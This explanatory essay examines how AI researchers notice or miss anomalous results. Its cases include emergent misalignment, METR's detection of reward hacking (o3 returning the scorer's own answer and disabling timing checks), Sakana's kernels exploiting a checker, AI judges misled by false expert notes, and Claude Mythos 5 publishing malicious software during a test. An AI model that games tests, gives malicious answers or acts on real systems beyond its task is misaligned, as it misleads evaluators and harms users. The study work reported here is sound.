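The revised paper's River Crossing test covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say that the "puzzle dynamics" change at six, but don't say that the puzzles they had used there were impossible. They argue that their conclusion stands because most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. That argument is fair for the smaller puzzles, which do have solutions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* repeated the test with only solvable cases and reports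 that models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. This conflicts less with the three-pair failures than it seems to, because puzzles with that many pairs need a boat that holds four, and the solution can then repeat the same round trip.

The impossible puzzles may have gone unnoticed because their scores looked normal. Models were already failing on smaller puzzles, so zeros at six pairs and above continued the trend. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a critique of the paper, calls it a "classic blunder" in interpreting evaluations to ignore mundane explanations in favour of the hypothesis being tested. If that happened here, the evaluators acted like Dunbar's biologists, who seldom looked for faults behind results they had predicted.

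With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are at most 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements. Shojaee and colleagues had already written a program that enforced the rules. With a small addition, it could have searched all of these arrangements in seconds and found that no sequence of permitted moves led to a solution.

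## Surprising AI results: some checked before publication, one after

Some odd AI results did prompt researchers to look closer, unlike the zeros on Apple's impossible puzzles. One team studying whether models can describe themselves noticed an odd self-rating and went on to discover emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. METR routinely read runs with suspiciously good scores and found models cheating. However, the company Sakana AI published speedups of up to 381 times before an outside reader discovered that its system had exploited a flaw in the checking code.

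### An odd self-rating

In late 2024, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI were testing whether models can describe habits they pick up from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialized dataset. They had fine-tuned models to choose risky gambles, and the models then called themselves "bold", although the training data did not contain words like "risk". The team wanted another example, Evans told Filan (2025) in *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology*, and chose a dataset of about 6,000 coding requests to which the assistant replies with code that hackers could exploit, without warning the user.

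The team wanted to know whether a model trained on this data would identify its code as insecure. It did, rating the code's security at 15 out of 100, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). But when the researchers asked how well aligned it was, it rated itself only 40 out of 100, much lower than the original model's rating of itself.

Betley's team could easily have dismissed this self-description as the model describing its bad code again. But its other self-descriptions had been accurate, so they took this one seriously. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes Betley's account of their reasoning: "So maybe we should see if it really is?" Like the Tufts students who trusted Galileo, they investigated partly because of something they already believed.

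The researchers first asked the model for a napalm recipe, as the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley had suggested. It refused, so this check found nothing. They then asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored or which historical figures to invite to dinner. Sometimes the model suggested taking a large dose of sleeping pills or inviting leading Nazis.

Betley and Evans described these events after they knew the finding was real, so their accounts may leave out other leads that produced no findings.

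### Ruling out ordinary explanations

Evans was sceptical at first. Heavy training on one narrow task can make a model incoherent at everything else, and some of its random answers will look malicious. So the team compared the model with others they had trained slightly differently.

| Ordinary explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any narrow training on code makes answers erratic | Train on secure code, with almost the same requests | At most about 1–2% misaligned answers |
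| Insecure code has this effect whatever the reason for writing it | Keep the insecure code, but have users request it for a security class | No broad misalignment |
| The model has merely lost its safeguards | Train a model to comply with harmful requests | Very few misaligned answers to open-ended questions |
| The training has damaged the model's abilities | Test its general knowledge | A small drop |

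The model trained on insecure code still refused most dangerous requests, so it had not simply lost its safeguards. This explained its refusal of the napalm request, which had earlier seemed uninformative.

The security class comparison suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered. Evans tentatively proposes that slipping security holes into an unsuspecting user's program is malicious, and the easiest way for training to produce this behaviour is to make the assistant's whole character more malicious.

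Betley and colleagues published the finding in February 2025. On eight questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. On a set of 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers in thousands of samples. The 6% is a better guide to how common the behaviour was, because the researchers had picked the eight questions after seeing interesting answers to them.

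Before publishing, they also guarded against hindsight by showing other researchers a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asking how surprising each would be. Those researchers found the real results highly surprising, which is useful evidence because many people later said they would have expected them.

### How the finding has held up

Other teams soon found the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it under a range of conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at Imperial College London got malicious answers 40% of the time after training models on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports.

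It is far from universal, though. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, wrote 240 new test prompts and trained each model on both insecure and secure code to subtract the effect of code training itself. The finding held in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, only two showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The misalignment also tended to appear late. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training before it appeared would have kept at least 90% of the model's skill at writing insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models and found that one of the newest, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed.

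Researchers have also questioned what causes the effect. In *Position* (2026), models trained on harmless aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent responses (5.9%), and those trained on scatological preferences did so in 47 of 1,039 (4.5%). An earlier study had found a rate of 4% after training on misaligned code. The comparison is loose because the models differed, but it suggests that malicious training data may not be necessary to produce the effect. A blog post, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, argues that the training removes a filter and makes the model sound more like a person.

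Later tests showed that one of the original comparisons was less clear-cut than it had looked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 still gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble the training data, for example by mentioning a class, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. In GPT-4o, the model the original team had mainly studied, the rate on the reworded questions was only 0.3%.

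Several of the original researchers, including Betley and Evans, worked on this retest. They chose to recheck their 2025 comparison even though it had supported their explanation, and they found a problem with it about a year later.

### METR reads the runs that look too good

METR's anomalies were scores that looked too good. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models scoring well by exploiting a test instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip (GPU). Its program searched the running test for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the GPU to finish, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

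METR looked for cheating in two ways. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, staff read the runs with abnormally high scores. When they found cheating in three groups of tasks, they read every run in those groups and found many more attempts. Most of these had failed, so they had not produced abnormally high scores. This method doesn't work on HCAST, a larger set of software tasks, because scores stop at 1 and a successful cheat looks like an ordinary pass. For those tasks, METR had another AI model flag suspicious transcripts, which staff then reviewed.

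The evaluators found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its HCAST runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and o3 eventually cheated in every run of one RE-Bench task.

METR also tried both methods on one set of runs by an older Claude model. The high scores led to three cases of cheating and the AI monitor found four, but only two cases were on both lists. If the methods miss cases independently, a standard estimate of the total is

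3 × 4 / 2 = 6

Together the two methods had found five cases of cheating, so they probably missed about one. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and both methods could miss subtle cheating. METR warned that its counts might be serious underestimates.

METR then tested whether o3 cheated because it misunderstood what the task's designers wanted. In one case, staff asked o3 ten times whether its plan to cheat fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the normal prompt. When the prompt asked for methods that the designer probably intended, it planned to cheat in 19 of 20, according to METR's figures as reproduced in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). The increase could easily be chance, but if o3 had been cheating because of a misunderstanding, the clearer instruction should have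 made cheating less common.

### How much the reading changed the scores

METR normally counts a successful cheat as a failure. This affects its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model completes half the time.

| Treatment of detected cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 2 hours 42 minutes | 11.3 hours |
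| Counted as success | 3 hours 50 minutes | More than 270 hours |

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, accepting the cheats would have raised the result by about 42%, which METR said would not change its conclusions. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, how it treated the cheats changed the result by a factor of at least 24. Discarding the runs with cheating gave a result of 71 hours, but the range was 13 to 11,400 hours because no data remained on several of the longest tasks.

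METR decided that none of these figures was a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of others. This was reasonable, since the test had failed. But it also means that METR relied on its expectations, and it might have been just as skeptical of a model that really had broken the trend.

METR also reads failures. In failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, staff found seven problematic tasks. Removing these would have raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this check "highly biased" because it covered only failures, and kept the lower figure as its main result. Audits of rejected answers to physics questions are biased in the same way.

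In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues, among other researchers, also called for routine reading of transcripts, but Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show that the practice was still uneven.

### Sakana's 381-fold speedup

In February 2025, Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced a system that used language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's GPUs. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported that it could translate operations from PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, into kernels and then make them faster over many attempts. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) repeats the company's claim in its headline, but the median speedup over all 250 tasks was only 1.34 times. The two most striking examples were 381 and 147 times.

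Sakana released about 30,000 of the kernels, and outsiders who tested some of them could not confirm the speedups. On February 22, the company published a correction, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces. Sakana thanked readers, including the user main_horse, and said that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, this had let kernels avoid the correctness check.

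Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that Sakana had used, describes an exploit of this kind. The kernel does nothing, so it runs very fast. The evaluation code marks it correct because the code reads the kernel's output from a part of memory that still holds the reference answer.

The o3 program at METR had used much the same trick, returning the scorer's own answer as its result. METR caught this by reading the runs with the best scores. If Sakana had done the same, it would have examined the run behind its 381-fold speedup, which was 284 times the median speedup.

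A rough calculation could also have raised doubts about the 147-fold speedup, which was for multiplying lower triangular matrices (square grids of numbers with only zeros above the diagonal). Multiplying two full grids with n rows takes about n³ multiplications by the usual method. If both are triangular, a program that skips the zeros needs only about n³/6, which could make it six times as fast. The remaining factor of about 25 would have to come from running more efficiently than PyTorch's routine for full matrices, which is already highly tuned. The benchmark's creators have since added guidance on judging whether a claimed speedup makes sense.

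Lange and colleagues used a program to check every answer rather than simply trusting the speeds, but they trusted the checker too much. Submitting a kernel that deliberately did nothing might have exposed the checker's flaw in minutes.

No public record shows how Sakana's researchers interpreted the 381 figure when they first saw it. They released the kernels, which allowed someone else to investigate, and they corrected the claim quickly.

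### Do people check bad news more than good news?

Sakana's case fits the idea that people examine unwelcome surprises more closely than welcome ones, as does OpenAI's trust in the A/B tests that favoured its sycophantic update. Ansari and colleagues, by contrast, audited physics benchmarks because the models' scores seemed too low.

Dunbar's biologists looked for faults when a result was unexpected, but an unexpected result can also be welcome. A 381-fold speedup should have surprised anyone who knew the median was 1.34, and it was also excellent news for a company presenting a new product. If surprise alone were enough to prompt a check, Sakana would probably have found the flaw first.

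Emergent misalignment is harder to fit to this pattern. Finding a dramatic and unexpected danger helps a safety researcher's career, and the paper got a great deal of attention. Yet Evans and colleagues worked hard to show that the result might be nothing. They may simply have been more careful. They also had to convince readers who would immediately ask whether the model was broken, so they almost had to run the comparisons to be believed. Sakana faced an equally obvious question about whether its kernels worked, but it already had a program that appeared to show they did.

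These few cases can't establish how common uneven scrutiny is, but its effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a team's results contain 20 errors, ten that make its system look better and ten that make it look worse. If the team finds and corrects eight of the unflattering errors but only two of the flattering ones, ten errors remain, eight of them flattering. The published results will then make the system look better than it is, even though nobody has cheated.

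Automated searches make this worse because they keep whatever scores highest, so the best results need more checking than the average ones. If only one in a thousand of Sakana's 30,000 kernels had exploited the checker, those 30 would have tended to end up among the apparent record-breakers.

METR's routine shows that a fixed procedure can partly make up for not having the right expectations. A reviewer who expects an ordinary result, or who just wants to finish the evaluation, will still open a transcript if the rule requires it. In 2025, METR also wrote that if blatant cheating disappeared, it would need to check more carefully, because models might have learned to hide it. It raised a similar concern in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

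Procedures still depend on the people who carry them out. Both of METR's detection methods produced many false alarms, and at Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives. Reviewers also have to decide what counts as cheating. On one task, agents tried to read the test files because they wrongly assumed the files contained the answers. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that the label was debatable.

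A rule also catches only the kind of anomaly it was written to catch. METR's rule for high scores would not have uncovered emergent misalignment, because the first clue was a low self-rating in a study of something else. Someone had to find that rating strange and ask more questions.

### Surprises that nobody publishes

Betley's team had a paper to write because the anomaly it found was real. If the model had just been broken, the team might have mentioned this in an appendix or not at all. Most of the anomalies that Dunbar's biologists followed up looked like errors. If AI research is similar, many careful investigations probably end with a dull explanation and no publication. Someone who looked only at famous discoveries would overestimate how often pursuing an odd result leads to one.

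Failed replications can also be hard to find. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, posted by xplorer1 on a personal website, reports an attempt to reproduce emergent misalignment in an open model with a cheaper training method. The model tended to produce code instead of malicious answers. The different training method may explain this result, but someone who read only the best-known papers would miss it.

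Also, no one knows how many researchers saw the effect before Betley and ignored it. Evans thinks it was not hard to discover and that the original GPT-4 might have shown it. People had been fine-tuning models on narrow tasks for years, and some may have seen a malicious answer and assumed the model was broken, which Evans also suspected at first.

Known mistakes are also a skewed sample. Testers found Sakana's error because the company had released its kernels and made a claim bold enough to attract them. A false 1.5x speedup in a private system would probably have gone unchallenged. METR's data come closer to allowing a fair comparison, because for some groups of tasks its staff read every run, including those in which nothing odd had happened.

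## Experiments on graders who are told what to expect

Experiments let researchers control what a grader expects, which they can't do in real cases that have already happened. They can choose what to tell the grader before it sees any evidence, then compare its verdicts with and without that information. AI judges suit these experiments because the same judge can assess a transcript twice with no memory of the first time. They also now do much of the reading in large evaluations, so their mistakes have practical consequences.

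### A false note from an expert

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether a false note could mislead AI judges that could check the facts themselves. The judges had the full transcript of an agent's run and tools to inspect the result, for example by running code or querying a database. Each of four judges assessed about 980 runs from five datasets, which covered databases, files, web research, command-line work and software bugs. Separate automatic checks established whether the agent had succeeded.

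Each judge first assessed every run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed the run three more times with a note in its instructions that always contradicted that verdict. The note said that a domain expert had reviewed the run and determined "with confidence" that the agent had met all the requirements, or that it had left some unmet.

| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned (average of five datasets) | Accuracy without the note | Accuracy if every note is false |
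|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 76% | 47% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 72% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 71% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 75% | 67% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 40%" matches the average for Opus 4.7. On individual datasets the share ranged from 3% to 77%, although the 77% comes from only 47 verdicts. Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with false notes, so a judge's accuracy without the note was a poor guide to how well it would resist false ones. Sonnet 4.6 resisted best, but it had also produced the transcripts in two of the datasets, which may have biased its verdicts in favor of its own work.

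On four of the five datasets, notes that predicted failure overturned more correct verdicts than notes that predicted success (53% versus 14% in web research). The exception was SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, where the agent's work usually came with passing tests that a judge could cite.

### A passing remark, and a request to check

Even a tentative remark had some effect. Brown and colleagues replaced the expert's note with a comment from someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent might not have finished. Such remarks overturned 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the expert's note.

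Some of these reversals would probably have happened without any remark. If a judge gets a borderline run right 80% of the time, the majority of three attempts will be right about 90% of the time, so a second set of three would reverse a correct verdict about one time in ten. Most runs are less borderline than that. Sonnet 4.6 reversed only 3% of its correct verdicts on SWE-bench Verified even with the expert's note, so chance can't explain the large effects, but it could account for part of the 11%.

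The researchers also varied the wording of the note, which brings the experiment closer to testing the difference between a confirmation frame and an inquiry frame. They gave Sonnet 4.6 transcripts of failed runs and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and asked it to mark any it found. They then added a note that named every error on the list, and measured the share of previously unmarked errors that the model now marked. If it had marked two of nine without the note and five with it, the effect would be three out of seven, or 43%.

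Notes that asserted that the errors were present had an effect of 65% or 46%, depending on the grammar. The effect was only 22% or 24% when the notes said that the expert had flagged the errors and that the judge should verify them. A note saying that the run "definitely" had the errors had almost three times the effect of one saying "possibly". Notes supposedly from a domain expert had an effect of 80%, compared with 38% for notes supposedly from another AI judge.

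These percentages measure how much the judge's assessments changed, not how often they were wrong, because there was no automatic check on which errors a transcript contained. Even the gentler notes told the judge which errors someone else had suspected, so a neutral instruction to find out what went wrong might have changed its assessments less. Still, telling this judge that a fault existed clearly influenced it more than asking it to look for one. The students in the gorilla experiment were more like the judge when it was asked to look, since nobody told them that their hypotheses were true.

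### Three ways to reach the wrong verdict

To find out why the judges changed their verdicts, Brown and colleagues had three AI models compare what each judge did with and without the note. The models sorted the harmful reversals into three types.

In over-trust, the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then abandons it. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge counted all 200 and confirmed that the agent had followed the rules, but still marked the run as a failure, writing that it would "defer to the expert's judgment".

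In hallucination, the judge invents evidence or a requirement to support the note. For instance, one judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly by size, then claimed that the official check would probably look in a different folder.

In under-investigation, the judge searches less thoroughly and stops at the first sign that the note is right. One agent had to analyse a database of about 300,000 employees, but made up 12 rows of data and analysed those instead. Without a note, the judge looked at the real tables and gave the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note saying that the work was complete, the judge never counted the real employees. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own data, called this a "minor concern" and gave the work 95.

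The judge in the last example detected an anomaly and explained it away. Over-trust is stranger because the judge follows up and gets a clear answer, but still defers to an expert about whom it has no information instead of deciding for itself.

Over-trust accounted for 67% of the harmful reversals by Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by the Opus judge. The other two judges' failures were more evenly spread. One of the three models that sorted the reversals was Opus 4.7 itself, so it was useful to have a human check. Three people labeled 97 of the reversals without seeing the models' labels, and classified 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% as hallucination. The models labeled 26 of the 97 as hallucination, nearly three times as many as the people did, so their labels probably overstate how often judges invent things.

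Over-trust was common, which explains why more investigation did not protect the Claude judges. They usually had the right evidence already and went wrong only when they chose a verdict. They reversed correct verdicts more often when they took more turns, while the other two judges did so less often.

These correlations do not show that checking makes the Claude judges worse. They were weak (between −0.27 and +0.23), and the researchers did not control how long the judges worked. A judge may keep checking because its evidence contradicts the note, as the judge with the 200 records did when it recounted them before deferring to the note. Difficult transcripts may also take longer to assess and leave the judge less certain.

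### What a warning costs

Brown and colleagues got the best result from the simplest remedy, a line telling the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion from the evidence. With this warning, Sonnet 4.6 reversed 5% of its correct verdicts instead of 18%. Making the judge cite specific evidence for each requirement lowered the figure only to 16%.

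But the warning also prevented some useful corrections. When the judge's first verdict was wrong, the note contradicting it was true. The note then led the judge to the right verdict 30% of the time without the warning and 12% of the time with it.

About a third of the corrections, across all four judges, came from better investigation. In one case, an agent claimed a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge from reading the list. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible and passed the run. With a note predicting failure, it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film was not on the list. Like the Tufts students who trusted Galileo, it investigated because it expected a particular answer, although this time the answer was right. The other corrections came from reinterpreting the same evidence or from deferring to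 a note that happened to be true.

The warning's value therefore depends on how reliable the notes are. Suppose Sonnet 4.6 assesses 1,000 runs and would get 750 right by itself. Assume that the notes are equally reliable whether or not the judge is right, and that a note agreeing with the judge changes nothing.

| Share of notes that are true | Correct verdicts without the warning | Correct verdicts with the warning |
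|---|---|---|
| 0% | 615 | 713 |
| 50% | 720 | 746 |
| 90% | 804 | 773 |

On these assumptions, the warning does more harm than good when more than about 68% of the notes are true. Real experts may well be that reliable, so a judge that gives some weight to an expert's opinion is not necessarily biased. This argument is much weaker when the judge has already counted the records and found them all.

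The warning may also work less well in practice. The researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note the judge would see, but someone running a real evaluation may not know which remark in the instructions is misleading.

### When the right answer sets the expectation

Graders can also mislead themselves when no note tells them what to expect. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to grade maths solutions that had the right answer but damaged reasoning, such as shuffled or missing steps. All nine could solve about 95% or more of the problems themselves, but the best grader, Claude Fable 5, recognized 83% of the damaged solutions as flawed, and GPT-5 recognized 52%.

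The models often solved the problem first, then checked whether the answers matched. Some noticed something odd but invented a reason to accept it, which the researchers call forced rationalization. One solution was mostly grand-sounding principles and simply asserted that the answer had to be 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, partly for an equation the solution did not contain.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the right answer was causing these mistakes. They took flawed solutions that four other models had accepted and changed the final answer by one, making it wrong, but left the reasoning alone. Each model then rejected between 51% and 87% of the solutions it had accepted before.

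The study also included 195 people, who correctly graded 75% of the solutions with damaged reasoning and solved 81% of the problems they were given. Their grading score is not directly comparable with the models' because people received only the easier problems. Both groups did badly when a step was missing, perhaps partly because graders can reasonably disagree about how much a solution may skip.

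An evaluator who sees that an agent reached the right result could make the same mistake and pay too little attention to how the agent got there.

### People checking a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied human graders who knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first of two experiments, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could rely on their own knowledge. Participants gave a first answer, questioned a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then answered again.

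The researchers gave each person four questions, chosen so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three. People began at 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and reached 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by accepting its answer every time.

Half of the participants first read two arguments written by an AI model, one for each answer. They scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But on the quarter of the questions that the model got wrong, those who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate. If the whole four-point difference came from those questions, the gap there would be roughly 16 points. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

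Some participants caught the model's mistakes by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40, the participant had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the right answer from the model's replies, or both. But in another 20, the model had simply given the right answer during the conversation. Questioning a model until it contradicts itself would work less well on a newer model whose mistakes are more consistent.

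People had more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each considered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list from GPT-4 of points to look up. The lists did not help, as people with one scored 73% and people without one scored 74%.

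After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and the researchers suspect that people became more confident each time they confirmed one. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this rise in confidence.

A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing the model's answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw the answer without a list. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the answer, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. One would expect this difference in spread if most people who saw the answer ended up agreeing with it. Seeing it may have helped the weakest researchers and held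 back the strongest, though ten people are too few to be sure.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of expecting the model to be right, because everyone who saw its answers received the same description of it. A persuasive explanation might have had the same effect on people who had heard nothing about the model's record. To separate the effect of expectation from that of the explanation, researchers could show all participants the same answers and tell half the participants that the model is usually wrong.

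### Claude Mythos 5 and its own evidence

The models in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests had also been told, falsely, that they had no internet access. Anthropic later examined how Claude Mythos 5, which was taking the test, not grading it, had interpreted evidence to the contrary. It showed separate copies of the model each output from the run on its own, such as a website's response, and asked whether it was evidence of a real or simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. During the run, the model had clearly described the evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times, for about 1% of its actions.

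The 79% comes from answers to a direct question, whereas the 1% counts remarks the model made unprompted while working. Such remarks can be rare even if a direct question would usually draw the same judgment.

The model's silence on some outputs cannot explain the whole gap, though. It described 72% of the outputs as part of a simulation and did not say whether another 27% were real. Even if it had been asked about those and called them all real, it would have called only 28% of the outputs real.

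Anthropic also replayed the run and interrupted it at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish malicious software, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By about action 250 of nearly 1,900, it did so in around 15%. Because Anthropic asked the model directly and the model had the full context, these answers are better evidence that its reading of the situation changed during the run.

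A second model provides a fairer comparison, because it spent part of its run openly debating whether the internet it had reached was real. It took 31% of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system. Separate copies, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, took 66% of it that way.

It is harder to tell how much of the difference came from the false statement, because the separate copies lacked the statement, the task and the history of the model's earlier actions. The statement was a reason to doubt the evidence, since a model told that a network is sealed could reasonably take a realistic website for a good imitation. A bias toward finishing the task or justifying earlier actions could have had the same effect.

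Another of Anthropic's tests suggests that the model's recent activity mattered. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it came immediately before the model's next turn, but in only 40% when there were three turns in between. A warning at the start of a judge's instructions might also become less effective over a long assessment, although nobody appears to have tested this. Biased reasoning in a transcript can also mislead an AI monitor.

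### Interviews with people who test AI

No published study appears to have recorded how an AI evaluation team frames a test and then tracked which odd outputs its members investigate. The nearest evidence comes from interviews.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets for red teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour). Twenty described the work as exploring an enormous number of possible prompts to find ones that break the model. The other two saw it as detecting content that fits existing categories, such as hate speech or self-contradiction.

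Evaluators with these different views also measured different things. The explorers cared about how many attacks succeeded and how varied they were, while the other two compared results with labels assigned in advance. This is some evidence that evaluators' framing is linked to what they look for.

However, exploration in this sense differs from an inquiry frame, because someone looking for successful attacks has already decided what counts as success and could ignore an output that is strange in some other way. The interviews also can't show which group follows up more anomalies, because the smaller group had only two people and the groups had different academic training. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students.

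*Organization Matters* (2025) describes similar interviews with red teamers in companies and universities. The interviews covered how participants would describe their work and how they respond to harmful output, which is closer to the question of follow-up, but the answers are again people's own accounts of what they do.

People who build products on top of existing models face a related problem. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 of them, and 12 said they began with informal "vibe checks" like those at OpenAI. Only three could explain at all clearly what they did. One of the three asked what had bothered them about an output and turned the answers into a list of criteria, which is a good example of problematizing.

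Another participant described watching people try out a voice assistant. Sometimes it did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff saw a bug, but the user was delighted and thought it had done what they wanted. The staff and the user judged the same output differently because they had expected different things.

The main finding of van der Maden and colleagues was that teams often collected results they could not act on, because they could not tell whether a fault came from the prompt, the document retrieval system or the model itself. This suggests a reason other than framing for leaving anomalies alone. Like Group F in the beach ball lab, the teams may not have known what to do next.

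The same paper cites an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, who found that 77% of the participants evaluated text-generating systems mainly to report results in academic papers, not to guide decisions about releasing a system. This resembles a hoops frame, but most of the participants were academics, for whom publishing is part of the job, and people who want a publication can still be curious about an odd result.

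Watching evaluators at work would be better than interviewing them, but researchers seldom get the chance. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues explain that companies usually keep their red teaming confidential, and that academics tend to do so until they publish. Even interviews were hard to arrange, and only three of the 16 people the team invited from industry agreed to take part.
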